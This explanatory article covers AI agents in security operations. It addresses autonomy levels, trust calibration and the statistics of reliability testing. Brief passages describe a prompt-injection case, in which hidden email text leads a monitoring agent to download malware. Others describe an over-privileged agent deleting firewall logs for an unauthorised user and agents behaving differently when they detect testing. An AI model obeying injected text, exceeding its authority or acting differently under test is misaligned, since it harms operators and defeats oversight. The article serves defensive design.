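# AI agents and chatbots in security work: what makes a system autonomous, and what justifies trusting it

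## How a security agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent in security work is a software system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to investigate signs of attack and sometimes to respond to them. It is an agent because the model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. A chatbot may run on the same model, but it returns text and leaves every action to the person who reads it. The difference matters most to the operator, the organisation that deploys the system, sets its permissions and answers for what it does, because an agent's mistake can affect the operator's computers without a person acting on it first.

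Most of this work falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to signs of attack. A monitoring program raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and an employee can raise one by pressing a "report" button. To look into an alert, an analyst queries a log search system, which collects records of logins, emails and network connections from across the organisation. The analyst's first decision is triage, which means either dismissing the alert or escalating it for deeper investigation. In triage, mistaking a real attack for harmless activity is a false negative, and the reverse is a false positive.

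In an invented case, a finance employee receives an email at 8:50 that appears to come from payroll and asks for a password on a linked page. The employee opens the link at 9:05. At 9:20 someone logs in to the employee's account from a country where the company has no staff, and at 9:40 the employee becomes suspicious and reports the email. The email may be phishing, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, and the login may be the attacker's. Or the email may be clumsy but genuine, and the login may come from the employee's own phone on a connection that runs through another country.

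### The case with a chatbot

The analyst on duty pastes the email into a chat window and asks whether it looks like phishing. The chatbot replies that the sender's address differs from the company's by one letter, and suggests checking whether anyone opened the link and what logins followed. The analyst runs that search, finds the 9:20 login, pastes the record into the chat and asks again. The chatbot now recommends locking the account. The analyst calls the employee, learns that they entered their password on the page, and locks the account.

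The model had only the facts the analyst pasted in, and the analyst made any changes to the company's systems. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. They write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for example by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly.

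### The case with an agent

Now suppose the company runs an agent. The employee's report creates an alert, which starts the agent before any analyst has typed anything. The software around the model gives it the email, the task and a list of tools. The model writes a short plan to find out who received the message, examine the link and check recent logins.

The agent's first tool call, a request from the model to an outside program, searches the mail records and finds that eleven people received the email and one of them opened the link. The agent therefore moves the logins to the top of its plan and retrieves them with a second call, including the one from abroad at 9:20. It searches for earlier logins from the same address and finds none. It then checks what happened in the session after the login and finds a new rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside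 mailbox. The agent concludes that the account is compromised, calls the tool that locks it, writes its searches, evidence and action into the case record, and stops.

Nobody wrote down the order of those searches in advance. If the mail records had shown that no one opened the link, the run could have ended after one more check.

Microsoft sells a system closely related to this one, the Security Alert Triage Agent, which originally handled only phishing reports. It runs automatically when a relevant alert appears. It has its own account, which the operator creates, and for phishing cases that account needs permission to read email content and manage alerts. Analysts can correct its verdicts in plain language, but a correction enters its memory only if an authorised person chooses to store it. The agent explains each verdict and shows the steps that led to it.

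Unlike the agent in the invented case, Microsoft's agent never locks anybody out. When the verdict is "malicious", it leaves the incident open for an analyst to decide what to do next. When the verdict is "false alarm", it resolves the alert itself. Automatic account locks do exist elsewhere in the same product family. Microsoft describes Defender, its security suite, disabling compromised accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub and ending their sessions. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* reports Microsoft's own figures that 90 percent of emails reported as phishing are harmless and that reviewing one can take an analyst up to 30 minutes. If those figures are right, the agent closes most cases alone, and any mistake in those cases is a false negative, meaning a malicious email is treated as harmless. Analysts can filter the queue for the agent's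 cases and check them again, but somebody has to decide to do so.

The same 90 percent shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to such a system. Take 1,000 reported emails, of which 100 are phishing, and an agent that flags 120, 90 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are attacks, here 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The F1 score combines the two and falls sharply if either is low:

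F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

This agent gives the right verdict on 960 of the 1,000 emails. A program that called every email harmless would be right on 900 and catch no attacks. An agent's tool calls can also be scored, which matters because an agent can reach the right verdict on the finance employee without running the search that would have justified it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets out precision, recall and F1 for tool calls. Recall is the share of necessary calls that the agent made correctly, and precision is the share of its calls that were correct.

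A security agent reads material that attackers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material a model reads to change what the system does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The same trick could make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but the analyst would then decide whether to believe it.

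### What makes the system act on its own

A language model cannot access a log or an account directly. It writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model receives on its next pass. This loop is central to the design. *Building effective agents*, engineering advice from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Without the loop, the system in the suspicious-email case could still run a search, but it could not use the result to choose the next one, and it would miss the forwarding rule.

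An agent's tools determine what it can do in principle, and its credentials determine what other systems will let it do. Its authority is what the operator permits it to do. Problems often arise when an agent can do more than it has authority to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical patching agent with write access to the whole file system. When a user outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its credentials allow both.

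An agent uses memory both within a case and across cases. Within a case, the model needs the earlier results in its input so that each new search can build on them. Across cases, stored lessons can change later verdicts. For example, an agent that once mistook the company's quarterly benefits email for phishing can avoid repeating the error.

An event, rather than a person, can start an agent's run. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied could start on events such as a new email or a database change and then carry out the task with no human involvement. All six were platforms on which businesses build agents. A run usually ends when the task is finished, but Anthropic notes that developers commonly add a limit, such as a maximum number of passes. In the email case, a limit of, say, thirty calls would stop the model from following one odd login through every system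 the company owns.

The loop and the tools make the system an agent. Credentials, memory and an automatic trigger extend its autonomy, meaning how far it proceeds without a person deciding or approving its steps. A system that an analyst starts by hand, and that can search logs but cannot lock anything, is still an agent.

The same model can therefore serve as a chatbot or an agent. A company could put one copy behind an analyst's chat window and connect an identical copy to the alert queue, with a log search tool and permission to lock accounts.

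A chat window doesn't show whether a system is a chatbot or an agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 use a conversational interface. Some products use the same window for answering questions and for long stretches of unattended work. The researchers cite OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as a case where users may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions on the web. An analyst who types "is this email phishing?" may get an opinion, or may start a run that ends with a colleague locked out. To find out which, the analyst has to check which tools and credentials the system has and whether it keeps working between messages.

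### Scripted playbooks, and the word "autonomous"

Software can also lock the finance employee's account without a language model. Many SOCs use playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps with fixed branches. A playbook for reported emails might look up the sender and the link on lists of known bad addresses. If either matches, it deletes every copy of the message and locks the account of anyone who opened the link, within seconds and without human approval. If neither matches, it passes the case to an analyst.

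The playbook cannot choose its path. If the attacker registered the web address that morning, it is not on any list, and the case goes to a person however alarming the 9:20 login looks. The playbook finds the forwarding rule only if an engineer thought to include that check beforehand. *The future of security operations depends on AI agents, not LLMs*, a March 2025 opinion article in Security Magazine, argues that such automation has had limited success because security decisions depend on organisational context that people carry in their heads or leave in unstructured documents.

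Anthropic's main architectural distinction is between workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written beforehand determines the path, even if a language model performs some of the steps. Workflows are predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks. In an agent, the model directs the process and its use of tools, which suits problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. The company advises using the simplest design that works, which often means not building an agent.

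The line between a workflow and an agent is harder to see in products than in definitions. Microsoft says its phishing agent differs from "static rules or pre-coded logic" because it interprets the context of each email afresh. That is valuable, but a workflow could do it too. In Microsoft's step-by-step account, the agent analyses the message, classifies it, adds threat intelligence, gives a verdict, and then escalates or resolves the case. This sequence is a workflow if code fixes what each step examines, and an agent if the model chooses its own searches along the way.

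*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) draws the same boundary using the distinction in robotics between automation and autonomy. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a welding arm on an assembly line, while an autonomous system adapts to situations that its designers never explicitly programmed. An older web scanner visits every page and flags whatever matches a known signature, while an AI agent can decide which parts of a site look promising and change its approach as results come in. Mayoral-Vilches objects that vendors sell automated systems as autonomous ones. XBOW, an AI system for authorised security testing that topped the leaderboard of a bug-reporting platform, carried the label "fully autonomous", although the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. He argues that buyers who believe such a label may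 cut oversight when they need it most.

That warning is fair, but it covers only part of the danger. The playbook in the email case has no autonomy in his sense, yet it has full authority to lock accounts, so a bad entry on its list of known addresses could lock out a whole department. For any system that acts, an operator therefore has to establish separately who or what picks the next step and who, if anyone, approves it.

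### Older and newer definitions of "agent"

The argument over the word is older than language models. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, called an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this lets in too much. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then taking input counts as sensing, producing output counts as acting, and every program is an agent. (Russell and Norvig, to be fair, had offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems and not as a way of dividing the world in two.)

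Franklin and Graesser's own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in a way that affects what it will sense later. They acknowledge that a thermostat meets these conditions, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits for the next call.

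In the suspicious email example, the 1996 definition separates the investigating agent from a chatbot but not from a mail filter. A chatbot that answers one question fails the definition, as the payroll program does. The agent meets it because each search determines what it reads next and the lock changes the logs it is reading. A mail filter that runs all day and blocks senders would also meet it, for the same reason as the thermostat. Unlike the filter, the agent is "flexible", which Franklin and Graesser's paper lists as an optional property and defines as having actions that are not scripted. That property is now the core of the definition that many developers use.

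Lassiter and Bent report that the term "agent" still has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which models direct their own processes and tool use. The email playbook could arguably meet OpenAI's definition, which concerns the result for the user, but it does not meet Anthropic's, which concerns who decides the steps. Lassiter and Bent prefer to measure degrees of "agenticness" along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory and intent over time.

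Staufer and colleagues needed a test that gives a yes or a no, and theirs is the most concrete of the recent ones. A system had to meet four conditions:

- autonomy, at least to the point where user and agent plan and carry out work together
- goal complexity, which in practice meant at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions
- interaction with an environment, including write access to a computer and a choice of tools
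- generality, the ability to handle loosely specified instructions and new tasks.

Most specialised security agents would fail the last condition, and the index deliberately excludes single-domain products. An email investigator that can search but not change anything would also fail the third. These exclusions suit a survey of general-purpose products, but they would rule out much of what a SOC might buy. The looser definition at the start, a model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, fits security work better.

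### Two scales of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and several groups have tried to grade it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an operator, meaning the person who directs the work (elsewhere in security, the operator is the deploying organisation). The analyst plans the investigation and the system helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The analyst and agent divide the searches between them, and the analyst can take over the agent's part at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the investigation but asks the analyst for advice, for example on whether finance staff ever travel to the country in question. The analyst can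 redirect the agent but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential step such as the lock. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Mayoral-Vilches adapted his scale from the car industry's levels for self-driving. It runs from 0 to 5 and grades a system by which of four jobs it performs by itself: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, and mitigating them. Level 0 is work with no tools, which he considers impossible in practice. At level 1, a professional uses conventional tools and makes every decision. At level 2, a language model helps to plan and a person carries out the work. At level 3, the system completes whole sequences in well-defined scenarios but needs people for unusual cases and for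 mitigation. At level 4, it attempts all four jobs under human oversight. Level 5 would handle everything in all conditions without human intervention, and in 2025 he classed it as aspirational.

The scale comes from security testing, so some of its terms need adapting to fit a defender's email case. Log searches can stand in for scanning and the account lock for mitigation, but exploitation has no counterpart. With these substitutions, the two scales compare as follows.

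| How the company handles the suspicious email | Level by the user's role (1 to 5) | Level on the cybersecurity scale (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst consults a chatbot and does the rest | 1, operator | 2 |
| Agent investigates and asks the analyst for advice | 3, consultant | 3 |
| Agent investigates and waits for consent to the lock | 4, approver | 3, or 4 on a generous reading |
| Agent locks the account; analyst can review and switch it off | 5, observer | 4 |
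| Fixed workflow with one model call locks the account unasked | 5, observer | Low: automation |

The scales roughly agree in the middle of the table and disagree at the bottom. Mayoral-Vilches rules out level 5 if a person can veto the system at any point, because that makes the person part of its decisions. He also counts review after the event as human involvement. An off-switch arguably allows such a veto, so the system that Feng and colleagues would place at the top of their scale is one level below the top on his. He is also stricter about approval than his level descriptions suggest. Level 4 allows for human oversight, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that a system requiring a human click is at most level 3, which is why the third row has two answers.

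The last row shows the deeper disagreement between the scales. Feng and colleagues measure how little people are involved, while the cybersecurity scale measures the range of what the machine can handle. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. The same is roughly true of a narrow email workflow that makes one model call with nobody watching. The cybersecurity scale puts that workflow near the bottom, with other predefined automation, because it doesn't adapt. A buyer therefore learns very little from an advertised "level 4" unless the vendor names the scale.

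*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) later restated the levels, but the difficulty remains. It matches them to three ways of working with AI: automation at levels 0 to 2; augmentation (person and system collaborating) at levels 2 to 4; and agency at levels 4 to 5. Because the ranges overlap, a level 4 system might work with a person who makes the final decision about the finance employee's account, or it might act on the account independently under general oversight.

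### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the argument that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy even when its capabilities and environment are fixed, and that more capable models need not mean more autonomous agents. To illustrate this, they describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools, computer and request, would work at each of the five levels. These descriptions are not experimental results.

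The email case supports the claim, at least when the agent's level is lowered. If the lock tool has to wait for an analyst's consent, the agent drops from level 5 to level 4. Without the trigger and the tools, it drops to level 1, even though the model is the same. Changing the settings can raise the level just as easily, but here the claim begins to look true by definition, because the level describes only how little the design involves the user. A model that misreads login records would still be at level 5 if it had the right to lock accounts, and it would lock the wrong ones. Whether the design is a good idea therefore depends on the model's capability.

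How much autonomy agents exercise in real use may depend on more than their designers' choices. The best evidence comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas gains in capability alone would probably have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that likely causes include growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

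Capability and autonomy can therefore vary separately. But the same study suggests that the developer alone does not determine autonomy. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and users can change that. The model also affects autonomy, since it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Working time is also a crude measure of autonomy, as the company concedes, because a faster model finishes sooner without being any less independent. Code is unusually easy to test and review, so a SOC should not expect the same pattern when agents lock accounts.

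Measuring autonomy raises another problem. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. If not, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. Suppose the tasks are old phishing reports and the pass mark is 95 percent correct verdicts. An agent that needs an analyst's advice to pass is rated level 3. With a stronger model and the rest of the design unchanged, it may pass unaided and be rated level 5. The procedure does detect design to some extent, since an agent with a compulsory approval step would stall in the first round whatever its model. But the rating still reflects both design and capability, which the theory separates.

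In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues assess autonomy without running the agent. They read the orchestration code, the software that surrounds the model, and score it for the impact of the actions it allows and the oversight it provides. If autonomy can be graded from that code, much of it must be a matter of design. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a quick first check but argue that it misses how the user and agent interact. An approval step looks the same in the code whether the analyst takes it seriously or clicks through without reading.

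An operator can always limit a capable agent to a low level of autonomy, using permission rules or a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what the agent can reach. Nobody has to give an agent more authority because it scored well on a capability test. But operators cannot dictate how the agent and its users will behave within the limits they set, or whether the agent's verdicts will be good.

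An operator can also set the level of autonomy separately for each of the agent's tools, using a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Lassiter and Bent reproduce. The scale has four levels: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person steps in, or acts with no person involved. In the suspicious-email case, the agent could search the logs with nobody involved, close a false alarm unless an analyst objects within the hour, and lock the account only if a person approves.

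## What would make trust in an agent justified

To choose a setting for each tool, an operator has to judge how often the agent will be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Letting the agent lock accounts without approval means trusting it to lock the right ones. A SOC can easily form a strong opinion of an agent without evidence that would justify trusting it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

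*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf) will further a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. An analyst who closes a case on the agent's verdict is relying on it, but may do so without trusting it because there is no time to repeat the searches. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), calls a system trustworthy to a "contract", meaning some stated behaviour, if the system can keep to it.

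Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities "overtrust", trust that falls short of them "distrust", and trust that matches them "calibrated". Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, name the resulting behaviours, calling overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them. In a SOC, disuse might mean analysts repeating every search by hand for a kind of case that the agent always gets right.

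Trust can also be at the right level by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose analysts trust an agent because its interface looks polished. The agent may be good, but they would trust it just as much if it were bad. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the system worse (or better), and measuring again. A SOC could try this with a weakened agent on a copy of its alert queue. If analysts trust the agent as much as before, their trust probably comes from something other than its performance, such as the fluent explanation beside each verdict.

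Lee and See add that trust should be specific to a function and should change when conditions change. An agent may read login records well but malware reports badly, and it may do worse when the company changes email providers. Trust is therefore justified only for a stated task, under stated conditions, and at a stated level of harm. "We trust the agent" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, after a reported phishing email and with complete login records, the agent locks the wrong account less than 1 percent of the time, and that a wrong lock causes no more than half a day of lost work.

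Evidence for such a claim can come from how the system reasons or from how it behaves. People can follow a small decision tree from start to finish, but not a large language model, so most of the evidence about a security agent is behavioural. Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on behaviour is essentially trust in the evaluation. It therefore matters how much an evaluation can establish.

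### What a run of clean trials proves

The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations, with invented figures for the agent and the company. Suppose an agent proposes 300 account locks, analysts check every one, and all 300 are right. If the agent's true chance of a wrong lock is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

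(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials the bound is 0.99 percent, so a flawless record of 300 locks is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The agent would need about 30,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure for industrial safety software, and 46,000 for 99 percent confidence. A company whose agent locks twenty accounts a week would collect 300 trials in 15 weeks and 30,000 in nearly 29 years.

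One wrong lock raises the number of trials needed to support the same 1 percent bound from about 300 to 473.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95 percent figure means a system worse than the bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this agent is 95 percent likely to be good enough. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the assessor believed before the trials and updates it with the results.

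The simplest Bayesian version treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m will also be clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If an agent has made 300 locks without a mistake, the chance that it will make another 300 without one is about even. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports the same tendency in a more cautious model, where confidence falls as the number of future successes required grows. A clean record is better support for trusting an agent over the next month than over the next five years, which is one argument for granting autonomy in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes that argument for aircraft, proposing that a type be certified for its first six months with a small fleet and that the experience gained be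 used to justify the next six.

### Errors across a whole case

Small error rates accumulate over the many steps of an investigation. If each of 40 independent steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and nobody repairs an error, the probability that all 40 succeed is 0.99^40, or 67 percent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula for flight software, which may process ten or more inputs a second. The phishing investigation described earlier took about six tool calls, so at 99 percent each, all of them would succeed 94 percent of the time. To complete 40 steps without error 99 percent of the time, an agent could fail only about once in 4,000 steps.

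Real agents repair some errors because they see the result of each call before choosing the next. If the agent in the 40-step case caught and fixed half its mistakes, its success rate would rise from 67 to 82 percent. One error can also lead to others. An agent that misreads the time zone of the 9:20 login will look in the wrong hour in every later search. The success rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how often whole cases succeed, so an operator should score whole cases.

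Even a score for whole cases doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore separate reliability from average success. They run each task several times and score the agent's consistency on it as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task the agent always gets right or always gets wrong scores 1, and a task it gets right half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds on 67 percent of cases might fail on the same third every time, perhaps because they all involve a log format it can't read. The operator could send those cases to an analyst and let the agent handle the rest. If the same number of failures were scattered at random, the operator couldn't predict which cases to send.

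### When real attacks are rare

Most alerts are harmless, and this changes the meaning of an error rate. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Its agent has 95 percent recall and wrongly escalates 5 percent of the harmless alerts. On an average day the results are:

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
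| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

The agent gives the right verdict on 95 percent of alerts, but a program that dismissed every alert would be right on 99.9 percent. The agent misses an attack every two days, and fewer than 2 percent of its escalations are real attacks.

This agent may still be worth having, because it cuts the number of alerts analysts must read from 10,000 to 509. But they will see more than fifty false alarms for every attack, and may stop taking the escalations seriously. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation, and say many occur because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. For half of this agent's escalations to be real, with recall unchanged, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

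A trial without errors can also be misleading when attacks are rare. A sample of 300 random alerts from this SOC contains, on average, 0.3 attacks, so the program that dismisses everything would make no mistakes on 74 percent of such samples. To show that an agent misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks, the operator needs to test it on 300 real attacks and see it catch all of them. At ten a day, that many would arrive within a month, but the operator could use them for the test only if somebody knew about every one. Analysts would have to recheck about 19,000 of the alerts the agent dismissed to find one missed attack.

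### When to remove the approval step

An operator can accept some errors if they cost less than preventing them. Let q be the chance that an action the agent proposes is wrong, r the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop, and L the loss from one wrong action. Removing approval then adds an expected loss of q × r × L per action. It saves c, the cost of the review, and d, the average harm that occurs while the action waits. The operator should remove approval when

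q × r × L < c + d

For the account lock, the agent has 300 clean trials, so a cautious value for q is the upper bound of 1 percent. Suppose a reviewer would stop 80 percent of wrong locks, and each wrong lock costs $400 in lost work and help-desk time. Without approval, the expected loss per lock rises by 0.01 × 0.8 × $400, or $3.20. A ten-minute review by a $60-an-hour analyst costs $10. The delay costs, say, another $20 on average, because an intruder who keeps access for another quarter of an hour will occasionally do expensive damage. Requiring approval therefore costs $30 to prevent an expected loss of $3.20, so the company should remove the requirement.

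Now suppose the agent can also disconnect the payment server, and a mistake there costs $50,000. The record on account locks is no evidence about this action. Even if the agent had 300 clean trials at disconnecting servers, the extra expected loss would be $400, and with the other figures unchanged approval should stay. Putting 3/n in place of q gives the number of clean trials that would justify removing it:

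n ≈ 3 × r × L / (c + d)

That is 32 trials for the account lock and 4,000 for the payment server. The amount of evidence an operator needs is proportional to the harm a mistake can do.

Dismissing an alert is also an action, so the rule applies to it too. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, a dismissed alert has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being a real attack. If a missed attack costs $100,000 on average and a reviewer would catch 80 percent of the misses, removing review adds about $4.20 in expected losses per dismissed alert. A three-minute second look costs $3, so by the rule the company should keep it, although that would occupy about sixty analysts a day. But people who read thousands of harmless alerts in a row may well catch fewer misses. If they catch only 40 percent, the added loss falls to $2.10 and the review costs more than it saves.

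With the more optimistic figure for reviewers, this company would let the agent lock accounts on its own but not close alerts. Microsoft's phishing agent does the opposite, resolving false alarms itself and leaving malicious cases to an analyst. The same rule would lead to Microsoft's design at a company where lockouts did more harm or attacks were rarer. The least certain number is often r, because a SOC seldom knows how many of an agent's mistakes its reviewers would notice.

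The expected-loss rule has a serious weakness. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company that could not survive the larger loss should not treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues also define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, but they leave this safety score out of their overall reliability average. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent could still get a respectable average. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. An operator can do something similar by first ruling out actions whose worst outcome is unacceptable, then applying the expected-loss rule to the rest.

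### Where the assumptions break down

All of this depends on the 3/n bound, which holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood list four for safety software: the trials are independent, the chance of failure stays constant, future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and somebody detects every failure. All four are hard to meet for a security agent. Ladkin and Littlewood complain that developers often want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs without checking these conditions.

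Trials are not independent when the cases resemble each other. If the 300 account locks all came from one phishing campaign with nearly identical emails, they are closer to a single trial. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, the probability that one failure is followed by another. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure if its failures are independent. If each failure has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, so that failures come in runs of about ten, their formula gives a 73 percent chance. If a failure is always followed by another, extra clean trials add no confidence.

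Salako and Zhao then apply the model to a nuclear protection system whose target is one failure in 10,000 demands. They suppose an assessor who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that test results are positively correlated, and who takes the most pessimistic view consistent with that doubt. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak and then sinks towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are easy or that the checking procedure misses failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a related analysis from 2022, finds that confidence does not collapse this way if the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults. That exception is unlikely to help an agent built on a large language model.

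Memory causes another kind of dependence. Ladkin and Littlewood require software to start each task from a known state, or at least to behave as if it did. An agent that stores lessons from earlier cases doesn't meet this requirement. An operator can clear the memory before every trial, but the result then applies only to an agent that works without those lessons.

The cases must also be representative, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that they be "identical", not merely similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The old operating records look excellent because they don't contain that combination. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see the software fail repeatedly. A security agent might have a similar blind spot for a login system that the company adopted after the trial. An agent may also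 behave differently in a trial if its model infers that it is being tested.

Detecting failures is harder in security than in most engineering. Butler and Finelli note that a tester must decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. They point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Locking an account creates the same problem. It ends the suspicious session, so the later logs don't record what the user would have done, and somebody has to call the employee to check. The type of error also matters, since four errors in 50,000 alerts could be four wasted investigations or four missed intruders.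 Salako and Muhammad show that records which count failures without separating false positives from false negatives can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Strictly speaking, an agent becomes a new, untested system whenever a vendor replaces its model or an operator edits its instructions or connects a new tool. Discarding all the earlier evidence is too harsh if the change was small, and Salako and Muhammad cite methods that count that evidence towards the new version when the assessor has good grounds to believe the change was an improvement. Those grounds can be weak for a new language model, since a model that is better on average may still be worse at reading one company's login records.

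Adversaries are the worst problem for a security agent because its failure rate depends on the inputs it receives, and attackers choose their inputs. If an agent misjudges 1 percent of phishing emails and an attacker discovers which kind, the attacker can send only that kind, and the failure rate for those emails approaches 100 percent. Ladkin and Littlewood mention in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew about the hidden maintenance mode could keep the software failing almost continuously. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements. Trials without failures on ordinary cases are evidence about accidental errors, but they do not establish a limit on what a determined attacker can make the agent do.

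### Failure rates too low to test

Even where every assumption holds, testing for very low failure rates takes too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not make testing practical either. Extrapolating from an experiment with six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that stood in the way of such reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

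They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. A security agent partly fits this exception, since a SOC can replay a year of old cases in much less than a year. But people still have to establish the right answer for each case, and future attacks may differ from the old ones.

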